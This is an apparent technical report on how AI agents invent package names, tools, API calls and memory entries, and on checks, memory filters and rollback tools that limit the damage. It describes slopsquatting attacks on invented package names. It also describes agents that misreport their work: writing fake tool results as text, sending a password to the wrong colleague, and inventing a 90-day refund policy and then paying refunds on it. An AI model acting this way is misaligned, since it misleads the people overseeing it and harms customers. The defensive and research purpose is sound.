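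Code alone doesn't always show which packages it needs. The researchers therefore collected names from install commands and asked each model to list the required packages, once from the code and once from the original task. They compared the names with lists of all packages in the two registries in January 2024. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were on neither list, including 205,474 distinct invented names. On average, 5.2% of the package names from OpenAI's GPT models were invented, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

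The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Asking the model again and looking for agreement is therefore a poor test of whether a package exists.

Spracklen and colleagues then tried three mitigations on two open models.

| Share of package names that were invented (%) | No mitigation | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
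|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14 | 12.24 | 13.04 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28 | 13.40 | 25.51 | 10.27 | 9.32 |

To test retrieval, the researchers wrote roughly 65,000 statements describing what popular Python packages are good for and added the five most relevant to each prompt. This halved CodeLlama's rate of invented package names but cut DeepSeek's by only a quarter, probably because the model could still use names other than those in the prompt. In self-refinement, the model checked whether each package name it had given was valid and answered again if it found a bad one, up to five times. This barely lowered CodeLlama's rate because it labelled most names as valid.

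Fine-tuning, or further training, on answers that contained only real packages worked best, but it made the models worse at writing working code. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a standard test of whether generated code works, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Because a lookup can also catch invented packages, few developers would accept a loss as large as DeepSeek's to avoid them.

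The rate at which leading commercial models invent packages has changed little since 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, which closed the gap between open and commercial models. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. Agents that can search may do better. In *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*, a 100-task test by the security vendor TrendAI, coding agents with live web search invented fewer packages than plain models.

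Later evidence on retrieval is mixed. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models in four programming languages. Retrieval from the package registries lowered the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. It cut the rate by 10.7 percentage points for Python and by more than 23 for Ruby and Rust, but raised it by 12.7 points for JavaScript, where seven of the eight models got worse. The researchers suspect that the JavaScript index or the way they searched it caused the increase.

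Djire and colleagues also checked whether the suggested packages suited the task. For each task, they listed ten real packages: the one the task was based on and the nine with the most similar descriptions. Averaged over models and methods, only about 15% of suggestions were on the list. The share of suitable suggestions may be higher, since a package can be useful without having a similar description. Even so, a model that has stopped inventing packages can still recommend unsuitable ones.

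### Making an invented name impossible

Retrieval shows the model real package names, and a stricter method prevents it from writing any others. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the package registry's own list. Once the model starts an install command, the software blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that could not lead to a listed package, and lets the name end only when it matches a listed name in full. Outside install commands, the model writes as usual.

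In tests with five models and two benchmarks, the rate of invented packages fell to zero in every setting. It had been 11.6% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B. Unlike fine-tuning, the method did not lower HumanEval scores. The rate is necessarily zero because the software cannot produce a name that is missing from the list. This applies only to install commands, so an invented import elsewhere in the code would still appear.

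The method guarantees that a package name is on the list, but not that it is the right one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests "google-protobuf" for Python, where no such package exists. The package it needs is called protobuf, but if the model has already written "google-", it may have to finish with some real package whose name begins that way. The method would then have replaced an invented package with a wrong one, which would install without showing the developer an error.

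The software also needs access to the token scores. A company that rents a model through an ordinary online interface would more likely look up the finished name, reject the command if the name isn't found, and send the error back to the model so it can try again.

Both versions have a weakness that a shop's order table doesn't, because strangers can add entries to a public registry. An attacker who learns which names models invent can register one of them and upload malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues reject a simple registry lookup as a defence. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended a non-existent package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three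 months, though some of those downloads may have been automated copying.

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, so one malicious upload could reach users of several providers. Registration seems rare so far, with about 1% of the invented names registered as real packages within six months. However, at least 23 names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

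An operator could block the installation of any package first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts such packages as hallucinated, because the model cannot have learned of them in training. This rule would also block some genuine new packages. A list of approved packages is safer, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

### Why documentation can make a call worse

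An agent that has chosen the right service still needs to know which arguments to supply. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether documentation helps. An API is the set of calls through which one program uses another. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, contains 622 Python tasks that each require one particular call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted a call as valid if a dummy function with the intended function's signature accepted it, which amounts to a schema check.

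Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 93.7% of tasks that used common functions, those that appeared more than 100 times in a large collection of public code. For functions that appeared ten times or fewer, the rate was 38.6%. The researchers then had the model draft a call, used the draft to search the documentation, and gave the model the results for a second attempt. They set the search to return the right page half the time.

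With documentation found by search, valid calls to rare functions rose to 47.9%, but valid calls to common functions fell to 54.6%. The model already knew the common functions, and a page about a different function led it away from a correct answer. It knew less about rare functions, so a wrong page did less harm there. In tests with the small open model StarCoder2-3B, documentation stopped hurting calls to common functions only when the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. When the search always succeeded, a short specification of the arguments raised valid calls across all functions from 41.8% to 86.8%.

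Jain and colleagues got better results by consulting the documentation only when the function in the model's draft was missing from the index or the model gave any part of its name a probability below 0.8. GPT-4o then wrote valid calls in 74.6% of tasks, compared with 66.4% without documentation and 51.5% when it always received documentation. They tested the index lookup alone on StarCoder2-3B, where it helped less with rare functions than always supplying documentation did, because the model sometimes chose an existing function that was wrong for the task.

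These models are now old, but the JavaScript result from Djire and colleagues shows that retrieval could still add errors in 2026. The cause may be different here. In JavaScript, the error rate also rose for weak models such as Gemma 1B, from 33.7% to 60.9%, so a faulty index seems more likely than interference with what the model already knew.

### When the agent ignores the result

A check that only returns a message works only if the agent acts on it. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond at moments when agents tend to go wrong. They ran agents in six simulated settings, including websites, an office and software projects. They saved the agent's full input just before a likely error and asked each model for the next action.

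In one case, an agent had to notify several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it clicked to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but the page still showed Mike's conversation. The agent assumed Mark's conversation was open and sent Mark's password details to Mike. The tool existed and the message was well formed, so the call would have passed a schema check. Software that compared the open conversation with the intended recipient before sending would have stopped the message.

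When the page had failed to change as expected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a hallucinated action in 20.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 38.5% and two Llama models in 56.4%. When the history contained explicit error messages, the rates were still 18.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.1% for GPT-4o. The models did worse when the user's goal was impossible, for example because a form lacked the field they had to fill in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then hallucinated in 45.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 59.3%.

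Zhang and colleagues selected these moments because they provoke errors, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only about three-quarters of a sample of 160. Still, the pattern matches the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, in which agents rarely acted on evidence that contradicted an error. This is a good reason to have the software refuse a bad refund rather than just warn the model, which may overlook the warning.

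### Does stronger reasoning lead to more invented tools?

Training models to reason at length has made them better at many tasks, but it may also make them less likely to report that they lack a tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, such as a question about the current time in a particular village, and withheld that tool. The right response was to say that the task was impossible. In a second version, the model received an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

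Without its tool, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated in 34.8% of responses, for instance by making up a clock function and its output. The researchers then trained it on tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The rate rose to 41.4% when the model learned to call tools directly, and to 90.2% when it had to write out its thoughts before acting. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate.

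The two training runs used the same data and reward, which suggests that the reasoning step caused the difference. But the model that wrote out its thoughts also learned the tool tasks much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, which may explain part of the difference. The effect was far smaller in the newer Qwen3 models, whose thinking mode users can switch on and off. In the 32-billion-parameter version, thinking raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one.

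Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for the opposite. After explicit error messages, the reasoning model DeepSeek-reasoner hallucinated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 33.8% for DeepSeek-chat. But when a coworker asked the agent about something it had no information on, the reasoning model hallucinated more often, in 42.8% of cases compared with 26.6%. Both models missed some cases because the inputs were too long for them. Perhaps reasoning helps a model notice contrary evidence in its input but makes it more likely to invent information when it has no evidence. This explanation would reconcile the two studies, but it rests on a few models that are small or more than a year old.

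Yin and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt did little to stop a model from inventing tools, and that training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced invented tools but also made the model less useful.

An invented tool is harmless if the agent tries to call it, because the schema check will reject the call. An agent that writes both the call and its result as ordinary text is more troublesome, because no request reaches the software to be rejected. The operator can catch this only by comparing what the agent claims to have done with the log of calls the software ran.

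### What the checks cost

The measured delays are small. Liu and colleagues report that their restriction on package names added between 0.05 and 0.3 seconds to each response, even though PyPI alone lists more than 700,000 packages. They keep the delay short by converting the list into a searchable form in advance and reusing it. Providing documentation takes longer because the model has to write its call twice, and Jain and colleagues warn against it where speed is crucial. Full documentation also added an average of 685 tokens to the prompt, while a description with a list of arguments added 95 and produced nearly as many valid calls. The two database reads for a refund usually take milliseconds, far less than the model needs to write the call.

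None of these studies counted how many valid actions a check would block, but mistakes in measuring how often models invent package names give some idea. Python's standard library modules don't appear in the public registry because nobody needs to install them. When Djire and colleagues left these modules out of their reference list, the apparent rate of invention rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. An import check that relied on the registry alone would therefore have rejected about one valid name in ten. Churilov first used package lists from 2025, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth after he switched to the live registries and stopped counting the import names of real packages as errors. Similarly, a shop whose refund check read an hour-old copy of the order table would turn away customers who had just placed an order.

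The engineering work is harder to estimate, and these studies give no figures for it. A schema describes one tool and changes only when the tool does. An existence lookup needs little more than a list and a key. Reading trusted data before a change takes more work, because someone has to decide for each action which facts must match, where the trusted copy of each fact is, and what happens when the policy changes. That work is probably worth doing for payments, deletions and messages to customers, even without a measured benefit, because one wrong refund can cost more than thousands of lookups. An agent that only opens a product page can do without it.

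## How do false entries get into an agent's memory, and can they be kept out?

An agent writes most of its memory entries itself, from its conversations and past tasks, so there is usually no separate record to check them against, as there is when software checks a refund request against a table of orders. In tests from 2025 and 2026, memory systems stored many statements that the conversation didn't support and missed many changes to facts they should have updated. Checking entries as they are written keeps some false ones out, but on real conversations many still get through, and stricter checks also reject true entries that the agent will need later.

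### Four operations and how each goes wrong

A memory system is software that decides what an agent stores and what it reads back. During extraction, a language model reads the latest conversation and writes short entries from it, such as "The customer prefers email". During updating, the system changes or deletes an entry in response to new information. During retrieval, the system finds the entries relevant to the current request, and the model uses them to answer or act.

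The refund agent's 90-day entry came from extraction, when the extracting model copied the agent's own claim into memory as a fact about the shop. Extraction can also turn true statements into a false one. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, describe a simulated user, Sharon Brown, who hopes to set up a sports academy and has general support from her social network. The memory system recorded that she was already building the academy and that her network was supporting that effort.

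The harm from updating comes mostly from updates the system misses. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 and the system misses the change, an entry that was true when the agent wrote it is now false. Many systems also merge and condense old entries from time to time, and this rewriting can introduce errors. Liu and Zhao followed entries through several rounds of rewriting. With the model Gemma, the share of entries that had the timing of an event wrong rose from 8.4% after extraction to 69.7% after the fourth round. With Qwen, it rose from 7.0% to 91.1%. Errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose about as steeply. The mix of entries also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

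Retrieval can return a false entry even when memory also holds the correction. *MemTrace* (2026) gives the example of a tally of bird species that had grown from 27 to 32. Memory contained both numbers, but the search returned only the older one. Even when the model receives the right entry, it can still give the wrong answer.

### Testing the operations separately

Most memory benchmarks test a system only with questions at the end, so a wrong answer could come from any of the four operations. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested extraction, updating and answering separately. They invented 20 users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over the years, and had language models write their conversations with an assistant. The standard version has 30,073 turns of dialogue, 3,467 questions and 14,948 memory points, which are labelled facts for checking what a system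 stored. The memory points include 3,122 updates and 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. Eight people checked a sample of 700 conversations and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

The researchers ran five memory systems, one of them in two versions, and scored each after every conversation. They measured these quantities:

- recall: memory points the system stored ÷ memory points it should have stored
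- accuracy: the average correctness score of everything it stored
- updates: correct, wrong and missed changes, each ÷ changes it should have made

| HaluMem, standard version (%) | Recall | Accuracy of entries | Distractors ignored | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
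| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 75.2 | 54.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 82.5 | 54.1 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |

Accuracy was below 62% for every system measured, which excludes Zep because it offered no way to list what it had extracted. Entries that matched one of the listed memory points were 86% to 92% accurate, so most of the errors were in the extra material the systems stored. The distractors come closest to the refund agent's mistake, since they test whether a system stores something only because the assistant said it. MemOS, which stored the most, ignored fewer than half of them. Memobase ignored four in five, but it also missed most of what it should have stored.

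The systems made wrong updates for about 1% or less of the changes due, and missed 37% to 94% of them. In a longer version of the test, padded with irrelevant dialogue to about a million tokens per user, they missed 34% to 99%. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate of wrong updates as a strength, because few changes reached the update stage. Of the updates each system actually made, 0.7% were wrong for MemOS, 6.6% for Supermemory and almost 10% for Memobase.

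A missed update doesn't always leave a stale entry. Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to extraction, since a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update. That leaves a gap in memory, which is less dangerous than an out-of-date policy. Stale entries were probably still a larger problem than wrong updates, because even a small share of the missed updates would outnumber the wrong ones.

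The exact figures warrant caution. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the answers, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make. Seven of HaluMem's nine authors also wrote the paper that introduced MemOS, the system with the best overall results. According to *Mnemon* (2026), whose system came eighth of 13 on the benchmark, the grader counts an answer as a hallucination if it adds details that aren't in the reference answer.

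Newer systems have far better reported scores. *MemReader* (2026) reports 95.7% extraction accuracy for one of its models, and 94.6% correct updates with 5.1% missed for another. The developers obtained these results themselves on a public benchmark, and gains there may not carry over to other tasks. *MemDerive* (2026) tested four memory systems on questions about data that keeps changing, and found that rankings on existing benchmarks did not predict the results. The systems answered between 30% and 48% of the questions correctly, while a plain keyword search of the raw records reached 58%. When the answer depended on a single event, the memory systems got 73% to 93% right, but with ten or more events they got only 15% to 27%. A shop that uses a memory system should therefore also keep the original conversations, since the extracted entries can omit details needed to answer a later question.

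### When the right entry is there and the answer is still wrong

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya's *Conversational Hallucination Drift* sorts memory failures into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. In the ordinary sense of the words, commission means adding something nobody said, and distortion means altering what was said. Omission covers cases where the model admits it couldn't find the information. Confabulation can occur even when the correct answer is in the model's input.

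A memory system built on the open model Qwen3-32B correctly answered 24.9% of the 500 questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. Three people labelled every question and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Separating omission from confabulation is useful because better search can fix an omission but can't stop a model from making something up even when it has been given the right entry. The system's accuracy was poor, however, and a stronger system may make a different mix of errors.

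*LazyMem* (2026) suggests that where errors begin depends on the questions as well as the system. Three annotators traced each error to the first operation that failed. On LongMemEval, 13 of 15 errors with a small model, and all 7 with a larger one, began when the system lost or distorted evidence while condensing the retrieved material. None began in retrieval. On LoCoMo, another set of long conversations, 24 of the small model's 60 errors began in retrieval and 24 in answering.

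### Agents copy their own past

Memory entries can also be records of earlier tasks, which the agent reads as worked examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such records are wrong, using three agents that ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network traffic. After each task, the agent could store the task and its own output, and on later tasks it retrieved one to four of the most similar records.

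The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agents' new output tended to resemble the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following and saw it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as well. It helps when the stored output is right, but otherwise the agent repeats the error and may store the result, leaving another bad example to copy in later tasks.

The researchers compared four rules for what to store. One stored nothing beyond the initial records, one stored everything, and one let a language model decide which outputs were good enough. The fourth, the strict rule, stored an output only if it met the standard when compared with the known right answer. This comparison stood in for a careful human reviewer.

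| Tasks done correctly (%) | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Store what matches the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did about the same. All three did best with strict selection. The language model's selection nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but left AgentDriver performing worse than it had with its starting memory, so it isn't safe to assume an automatic filter will help without testing it on the task in question.

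To isolate the effect of bad records, Xiong and colleagues reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the gap between the two runs widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's approval to decide what to store. Adding errors to the initial memory caused performance to drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new. Deleting the 90-day line from the refund agent's memory may therefore not be enough, because the records of refunds it has already approved at 60 and 75 days could still serve as precedents.

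### Scoring an entry before storing it

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends checking an agent's outputs before the agent writes them to memory. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* advises developers to compare each output with a reference text, block it if it scores below a threshold, and have a second model review high-stakes outputs. AWS doesn't report how many false entries this would stop, but other researchers have tested similar checks.

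In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) ask a language model to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports a proposed entry. They repeat the question five times and store the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7. They tested this on true facts from conversations and a false copy of each, so half of the proposed entries were false. They made each false copy by changing one detail, such as replacing Sweden with Germany as the country Caroline had moved from.

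With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the check lowered the share of false entries from 50% to 34.1% on LoCoMo and to 36.7% on a second set of conversations. With two other models, the share fell to about 19% on LoCoMo. On short, artificial texts, it fell to 1.2% with Qwen, which Zhang and Li regard as an upper bound on the method's performance. The check took about a third of a second per entry. Its main drawback was that it rejected 42% of the true facts on LoCoMo, where the supporting evidence was often implicit or scattered over many turns. It rejected only 7% on the second set, where people stated facts about themselves outright.

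The tests on real conversations used just 50 and 41 pairs of facts, and the true version of each fact was already in memory when the false one arrived. The refund agent, by contrast, had no stored 30-day rule to contradict what it invented. Liu and Zhao's test is harder because it used 391 entries that memory systems had written with no planted errors. The earlier conversations supported 313 of these entries but not the other 78 (20%). Models assigned these labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

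Three models then decided which entries to admit to memory, each under three procedures. They accepted 84% to 97% of the supported entries, but also 59% to 90% of the unsupported ones. At these rates, an extra model call on every write would have reduced the share of unsupported entries in memory only slightly, from 20% to between 14% and 19%.

Unsupported entries are hard to keep out partly because they often consist of supported pieces, as with Sharon Brown's academy. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao spread plausible pieces of evidence over several passages with nothing connecting them. Qwen caught only about one in ten of the invalid entries. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible pieces with irrelevant text, models accepted at most 10% of the invalid entries, compared with 65% to 88% when the pieces were plausible.

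Asking for more detailed checks can make models reject valid entries. Adding four further details to verify, all of them true, cut Llama's acceptance of valid entries from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%, while Qwen's barely changed. These rejections matter because a missing entry can do as much damage as a false one. On questions that depended on a particular entry, distorting it raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and leaving it out raised the rate by 93 to 99. A shop may still prefer a missing entry, since an agent with no stored return window can open the policy, while an agent with a false one pays out money.

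The choice of reference text probably matters more than the threshold. A check of the 90-day line against the session will find support for it, because the agent wrote "90 days" there, but a check against the shop's policy document would reject it. For facts that have a system of record, the operator should use that record as the reference or not let the agent store the fact. Preferences and events from a customer's life have no such record, so the operator can check them only against the conversation. People can also corrupt an agent's memory deliberately, and the check is then only as reliable as its source, as it is for grounded answers.

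### Labels and second opinions

AWS also recommends storing a confidence score and the grounding check's results with each entry. These labels make entries easier to audit, but there is less evidence that they keep false ones out. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested a filter that used several signals, including a source label, to decide what to store. On questions about Wikipedia material, removing the source label lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. The filter as a whole had a much larger effect. On pharmacology facts that the model couldn't have learned in training, mixed with eight times as many distractors, it kept accuracy at 96.6%, compared with 80.2% for a method that filters when the agent reads from memory.

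Source labels are also often incomplete. Liu and Zhao found that the passages cited by the memory writer failed to support 42.5% of the entries in one collection and 51.0% in another. A search of the earlier conversations found support for about 60% of those entries. Deleting every entry with an inadequate citation would therefore remove more true entries than false ones.

Confirmation by a second source is a stronger safeguard if the sources are independent, but five agents may repeat a claim because they all read the same outdated note. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) built a filter that counts reports that share a source, prompt or tool as one report. It also looks for evidence against the claim and checks where the claim applies, then stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

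The researchers compared several rules on 120 proposed entries from their own projects, which people had labelled. A rule that counted different sources and checked the scope of the claim stored 105 entries, 39 of them unsafe. Their filter stored 31, only one of them unsafe, but it found 45% of the good entries without human review and sent 69% of all candidates to a person. Two simpler approaches did nearly as well or better, depending on how many errors and how much human review the operator can accept. GPT-5.5 judged each entry from its evidence and stored 72, 7 of them unsafe, while sending 38% for review. Sending every claim without independent support to a person gave an error rate of 3.3% and found 88% of the good entries, but required review of 49% of candidates.

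The same filter failed on material from outside Qi and colleagues' projects. They had two people review 133 proposed entries from public records of coding agents, choosing ones where a mistake would have a high impact. The reviewers judged none safe to store automatically, though the filter had passed 11 of them. Many were boilerplate, file listings or notes about a single debugging session. The reviewers gave the same label to only 59% of the entries before they settled their differences. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a doubtful entry or set it aside.

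### Setting entries aside and letting them expire

An operator can quarantine a doubtful entry so that the agent can't use it until somebody has checked it. AWS recommends this for entries already in memory too. It also advises that when a check catches one hallucination, the system should flag everything the agent stored in that session and warn other agents that may have read those entries. AWS reports no measured effect for this advice. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the safest rules sent half or more of all candidate entries to a person for review. That is likely to be too many for an agent that writes hundreds of entries a day, unless the operator reserves review for entries that can lead to a payment or another high-stakes action.

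Expiry, or deleting old records, is supposed to remove false entries that the earlier checks missed. In one of two deletion methods that Xiong and colleagues tested, the agent dropped records it had seldom retrieved over a given period. This shrank memory by 60% or more and changed performance by less than two percentage points. The method saves space but would not remove the 90-day line, because the agent reads it 20 times a month.

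The other method deleted a record if the agent had used it several times and those tasks had gone badly on average. With the strict evaluator, this raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a language model as the evaluator, the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the evaluator's ratings sometimes caused useful records to be deleted. With a refund agent, a wrongly approved refund would also look like a success, because the payment goes through and the customer is happy. The error would be found only by checking the refund against the policy.

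A fixed expiry date would suit policies and prices better, because the agent would have to look the fact up again regardless of what had happened in the meantime. The tests of the two deletion methods didn't cover expiry dates, and their benefit would depend on how often the facts change. Outright deletion also destroys evidence. AWS's own memory service instead keeps an outdated entry and marks it as invalid, so an operator can still see what the agent had in memory when it paid a refund.

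## Can an agent's memory be returned to a state before the error?

An operator can restore an agent's memory if the software has kept earlier versions and someone knows which one to choose. Copying an old version back is ordinary database work. It is harder to find the right version, keep the true entries the agent has written since the error, and deal with any refunds it has already paid. In a 2026 experiment, software that searched for a version based on a plain-language request chose exactly the right one in a fifth to a third of cases.

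### From a write to a rollback

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, describe a version-control layer for agents built with Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK). Each time an agent writes to its long-term memory, the software takes four steps:

1. It adds the write and the time to the end of a log, and never changes the earlier lines.
2. It takes a snapshot of the whole memory as it now stands.
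3. It stores the snapshot as a new version, with a number and a short description of what changed.
4. It moves a pointer, called HEAD, to the new version.

These steps form a single database transaction, so if one of them fails, none takes effect. The agent reads only the version that HEAD points to.

To roll back, the software replaces the current memory with the snapshot of the chosen version, moves HEAD to that version and deletes all later versions. It could also rebuild an earlier state from the log alone, by repeating the writes in order up to the chosen version. Snapshots take more storage but make restoring faster.

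Many agents find memory entries through a separate search index, which must also be restored to its earlier state. ChronoMem updates the index after the transaction has finished and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. If it fails, a search could still return an entry that the memory no longer contains. Running the update twice does no harm, so after a rollback the operator should search for the false entry and repeat the update if the search returns it.

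### Five writes, one of them false

Suppose the refund agent's memory starts empty and the agent makes five writes, the third of which is false.

| Version | Entry added | True? | Still there after restoring version 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer on account 7710 prefers email | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The courier doesn't collect on Sundays | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The return window is 90 days | No | No |
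| 4 | The shop has refunded £40 for order 48213 | Yes | No |
| 5 | The customer on account 8832 has moved to Leeds | Yes | No |

Version 2 is the last one without the false entry. Restoring it removes the 90-day line, but also two true entries, the customer's move to Leeds and the refund for order 48213. Losing the refund record is more serious, because the agent might refund the order again unless the refund tool checks the shop's ledger. *MemSecBench* (2026), which tracks how agents' memories are poisoned and repaired, counts a repair as a failure if it removes sound entries along with the bad one.

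The loss grows with the time it takes to notice the error. If the agent writes 20 entries a day and the shop finds the mistake after a month, restoring the last clean version discards about 600 entries. An operator could restore version 2 and then repeat the fourth and fifth writes from the log, but this gets harder when later entries depend on the false one.

A memory that overwrites old text keeps no earlier state to return to. If the third write had replaced a correct line giving a 30-day window, the memory would hold no record of that line, and the operator would have to look up the policy.

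With per-entry revisions, the software keeps a separate history for each entry, so the operator can restore the 30-day line without changing anything else. If the agent had created the 90-day line from scratch, there would be no earlier revision to restore, and the operator would delete the entry. Neither step corrects other entries that the agent based on the false one. If the agent had also saved a note that a 75-day-old purchase qualified for a refund, the operator would have to find that note separately, whereas a whole-memory rollback would remove it automatically.

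Other stores record when each fact was valid. Like AWS's memory service, a store developed by iii keeps outdated entries, and it marks each with an end date. This suits a policy change, such as a cut in the return window from 30 days to 14. It suits the 90-day line less well, because an end date implies that the line was true until then. Su and colleagues mention stores that record both when each fact was true in the world and when the system took it in. With both times, the shop could record that the 90-day rule was never in force but was in the agent's memory from 3 March to 10 April.

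### What existing products restore

Memory products from Google and Anthropic keep a history for each entry, while the undo features in Google's and OpenAI's toolkits act on a single conversation.

| System | What it restores | How long the history lasts | Effect on the 90-day line in long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's memory revisions | One entry | 365 days by default, but 48 hours once the entry is deleted | Replaced with earlier text, if there is any |
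| Anthropic's memory stores | One entry | 30 days, longer for the most recent versions | Replaced with earlier text, if there is any |
| Google's session rewind | One session | Undone requests stay in the log | None |
| OpenAI's session history | One conversation | Removed items leave the stored history | None |
| ChronoMem | The whole memory | Until a rollback deletes the later versions | Removed, along with everything written after it |

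Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains that when the system generates an entry from a conversation, the revision also holds what the system extracted before merging it with existing text. An operator can see whether a false statement came from the extraction or the merging. Developers can label revisions with the source of the data and filter an entry's history by that label. They can also switch the history off, which would leave nothing to restore. The 48-hour limit matters most to a shop that reacts quickly, because if it deletes the 90-day line on finding it, it has two days to copy the line's history before losing access.

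Anthropic's memory stores have no restore command. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer instead reads the old version and writes its text back, which creates a new version. Old versions remain after an entry is deleted, so deleting the 90-day line does not shorten the time they are kept. But they may be gone by the time a shop discovers the error in its quarterly accounts, unless it has exported them. Anthropic also offers a process that condenses scattered entries into a new store and leaves the original unchanged. If condensing introduces errors, as repeated rewriting did in Liu and Zhao's tests, the shop can return to the original entries.

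The session tools have a narrower purpose. With Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a developer can undo a chosen request and every later one in the session, so the model no longer sees them. The software doesn't restore data that belongs to the user or the whole application, and IQ AI, whose own agent toolkit has a similar feature, warns that rewinding leaves entries in long-term memory untouched. Rewinding the session in which the refund agent invented the 90-day window would therefore remove the error from that conversation, but the agent could still use the saved line with next week's customer.

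OpenAI's *Sessions* describes still simpler tools. A developer can remove the latest item from a conversation, clear the conversation, or, in one version of the software, start a new branch from an earlier turn. These tools are enough to withdraw a badly worded question and its answer, but they are little help once an error has reached another store.

### Version control for coding agents

Programmers use Git to save, compare and restore versions of their code. *Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent manage its own notes in a similar way. The notes are text files containing a plan, a detailed log and a summary of progress. The agent can save a milestone, open a branch to try another approach, merge that branch into the main plan, or look up earlier work.

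Wu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, using Claude 4 Sonnet. They added the parts of the system step by step:

| Parts included | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2 |
| Plan and saved milestones | 69.1 |
| Also detailed logs and a way to look them up | 75.3 |
| Also information about the project's structure | 77.8 |
| Also branching and merging | 80.2 |

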